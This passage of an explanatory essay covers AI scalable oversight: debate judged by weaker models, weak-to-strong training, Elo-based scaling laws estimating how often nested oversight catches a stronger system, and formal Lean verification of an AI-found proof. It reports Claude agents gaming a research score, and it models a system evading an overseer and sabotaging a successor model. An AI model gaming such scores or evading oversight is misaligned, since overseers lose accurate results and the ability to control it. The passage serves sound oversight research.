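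Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate worked better than having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was just a weaker model, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Verified quotations can make up for a judge not having read a story, but they help less when the judge can't follow the reasoning. The owner of an AI-run company would often both lack information the AI has and be unable to follow its reasoning.

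### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training tests whether a capable model can learn what its overseers want from their imperfect instructions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained a large model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes, and checked whether the large model performed better than the small one.

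They scored the result by how much of the gap it closed:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers, and the student is the same model trained on the teacher's answers instead. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 84, training has recovered 24/30, or 80%, of the gap. GPT-4, trained on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what an overseer needs.

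In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude the research problem itself. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week. Nine Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their best method also recovered 94% on new math tasks and 47% on coding tasks, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

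Some of the agents had also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematical question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Anthropic's researchers were able to spot and disqualify such entries because they understood the experiment and already had the correct answers. Without those answers, nobody could calculate the ceiling or tell whether 97% was real.

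### How fast oversight fails as the gap grows

Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to predict when a weaker overseer would succeed. Their *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between the overseer and the system, and gives each side an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. If a player's rating is D points below an opponent's, the chance of winning is

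1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player wins one game in 11. General ability matters more in some games than in others, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate rating for each side of each game. This rating rises with general ability between a level where a model is hopeless and a level where more ability no longer helps.

They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps in strength make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. Against a system 400 points stronger, one direct check succeeds half the time. Two checks across gaps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four checks, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. If the rules gave the overseer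 no advantage, adding steps would lower the overall chance of success.

Engels and colleagues estimated how often nested oversight would succeed at a general gap of 400 points. Their estimates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of finding hidden opponents), 10.0% in finding a flaw that a model had planted in code, and 9.4% in a simulated war game. The estimates were lower still for stronger systems.

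These estimates come from games among 2025 models, and a real overseer could have advantages the games leave out, such as cutting off a system's network access. She may also get more than one chance to catch it. If a system had to get past her ten times and the attempts were independent, a 51.7% chance of catching it each time would leave it a 0.07% chance of success. If her chance of catching it were 9.4%, it would get through all ten more than a third of the time. But repeated chances help only if the first failure does no lasting damage, and a laboratory might not be able to recover from training its next model with a sabotaged one.

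### Seventeen million lines that nobody has to read

Mathematics offers a much stronger form of control. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

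People do have to read the statement being proved. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely related to how prime numbers are distributed, has a real part of exactly ½, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians had already written this statement in Lean, in a line or two, along with the definitions it relies on. They could examine the statement and definitions at leisure, without Claude's help.

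A fairly small program called the kernel then accepts each step of the proof only if it follows from earlier ones by Lean's rules. Lean can also list every basic assumption behind a theorem, so no false assumption can be hidden in the proof. The day after the release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later reported that computer checks had also confirmed a second version of only 76,000 lines.

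The check works even if Claude is a far better mathematician than the people checking it, and regardless of what Claude was trying to do. The proof checker's kernel rejects a false step every time, however persuasive the argument is or how often Claude tries again. This is Aghion and Tirole's case of an agent whose evidence the principal can verify. The remaining risks are a mistake in the statement or in the checker, and people can look for these by inspecting the statement and the checker, which are much shorter than the proof.

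Ordinary review is a weaker check on proofs than formal verification. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with Lean-style formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. A formal checker would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

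Few organizations could state their goals in this form. The parcel company can prove that its software never schedules a driver for more than ten hours, and Knight Capital could have proved that its software never sent an order that would take an account past its limit. But no proof could establish that a parcel had reached the right person, because that depends on the world outside the software. To prove that drivers were treated fairly, the owner would first have to define fair treatment, and she would probably discover what her definition lacked only when a driver complained.

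How Claude found a proof also makes no difference to whether the proof is valid, whereas the parcel owner has to care how her company met its delivery times. Even in mathematics, though, the laboratory has to control how its agents behave while they work. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, and it cites the scale of such projects as one reason for keeping research models in isolation.
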